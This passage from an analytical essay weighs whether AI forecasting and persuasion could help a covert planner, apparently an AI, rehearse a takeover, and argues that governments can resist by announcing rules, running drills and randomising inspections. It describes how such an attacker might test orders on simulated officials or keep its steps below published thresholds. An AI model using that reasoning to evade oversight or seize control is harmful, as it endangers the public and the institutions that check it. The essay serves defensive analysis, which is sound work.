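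AI forecasting improved sharply in 2026. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional human forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on the same questions. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. In summer 2026 it scored −0.26 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), and a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

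In July, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reported a similar result on the institute's own benchmark, though it had to extrapolate from superforecasters' predictions last collected in 2024. On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the system, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026). The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the contest covered only four months.

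The results so far fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since AI has roughly caught up with the best people and has not clearly passed them. But we would see the same results if AI were on its way to passing them. If the scores stay near zero for another year or two while the underlying models keep improving, the case for a limit near human performance will be much stronger.

AI systems may also owe some of their accuracy to other forecasters. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters receive the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters, human or AI, reliably beat that price. Good Judgment (2026), in *Not So Fast*, describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system predicted American interest-rate decisions as well as the market did. According to the system's own explanation, one of those predictions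 relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison. A planner with a secret strategy has no such price to consult, because nobody is betting on the response to a plan that hasn't been disclosed.

Rehearsal also requires a harder kind of forecast than these contests mostly test, because the planner wants to know what people will do *if* it takes a particular action. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters. Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what an action would cause. Governments that impose curfews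 tend to have more riots than those that don't, but this doesn't mean that curfews cause riots. To separate causation from correlation, the institute is using a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on.

Greater capability doesn't always help, either. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable language models made worse forecasts for quantities that grow faster and faster but may abruptly change course, as epidemics and financial bubbles do. Resistance to an exposed plot could spread in a similar way.

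The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI moved opinions further than elite debaters did, so trained people had not reached the limit of persuasion in that setting. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests, which is different from changing their opinions on a policy. They had already made this criticism of earlier tests, in which participants could lose at most a small bonus that went to charity.

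### Governments can announce their rules

A planner's opponents will have AI too. Barak and Edelman argue that the relevant contest is between an AI system with long-term plans and people who use AI for shorter tasks, such as securing computers and detecting false information. Governments also buy forecasts. The AI forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government, according to *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

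A government that tests its defences on a simulated society faces the same objection as an attacker, because its simulated attackers and citizens also come from past records. But it can announce its rules, and Lucas argued that people's response to a policy can be forecast only if they know the rule behind it. Suppose a parliament passes a law that voids orders from anyone who takes office unlawfully and protects the jobs of officials who refuse them. Every official then knows the rule and knows that the others do too. If officials mostly do what they expect their colleagues to do, the law could make refusal the expected choice. A hidden attacker can't prepare officials to obey in the same way without revealing its plan to take over.

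Openness also lets a government practise on the real population. It can send officials a suspicious order as part of a drill and count how many check it before complying. People may behave differently when the danger is real, but at least the data come from the population the government wants to understand. A covert attacker has to test the same order on simulated officials or risk discovery.

Reading the announcement and watching the drill don't always help an attacker. If a rule is meant to deter attackers, the government wants them to read it. With inspections, a government can publish the odds of inspecting each place and keep secret only where it will inspect next. Suppose an auditor can check only one of two departments each month, and a thief could steal 100 from the larger or 50 from the smaller if that department goes unchecked. If the auditor picks at random and checks the larger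 department two-thirds of the time, the thief can expect to steal about 33 from either, so knowing the odds doesn't help him. If the auditor instead always checked the larger department and relied on secrecy, a thief who found out could take 50 from the smaller one every month.

Publishing a rule can also make an attacker easier to forecast. A government that keeps its rule secret has to guess what the attacker wants and what they believe about the rule. If the rule is public, a government that knows the attacker's aims and options can work out the attacker's best reply, as Lucas did for firms facing a tax credit. But the government may not know the options. After airports installed metal detectors, some terrorists turned to kidnapping, and an attacker who reads a published rule can look for whatever it leaves out.

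Exact thresholds are especially easy to exploit. American banks have to report cash deposits above $10,000, so people with something to hide began making several smaller ones. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split deposits to avoid the report. An attacker could use a published threshold for investigating political influence in the same way, keeping each step small enough to stay below it. The government could announce that it will look at patterns and totals but keep the exact figures private. But the vaguer the announcement, the less citizens know about how the government will behave, and the harder their response is to forecast.

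Announcing rules therefore helps most in forecasting how a government's own officials and citizens will respond, provided they believe it will keep its word. It helps less against an attacker with options the government hasn't thought of. An attacker can announce rules too, for example by publicly threatening to cut off electricity unless a government gives way. People's response is then easier to forecast because they know what will happen if they refuse, but they also know that they are under attack.
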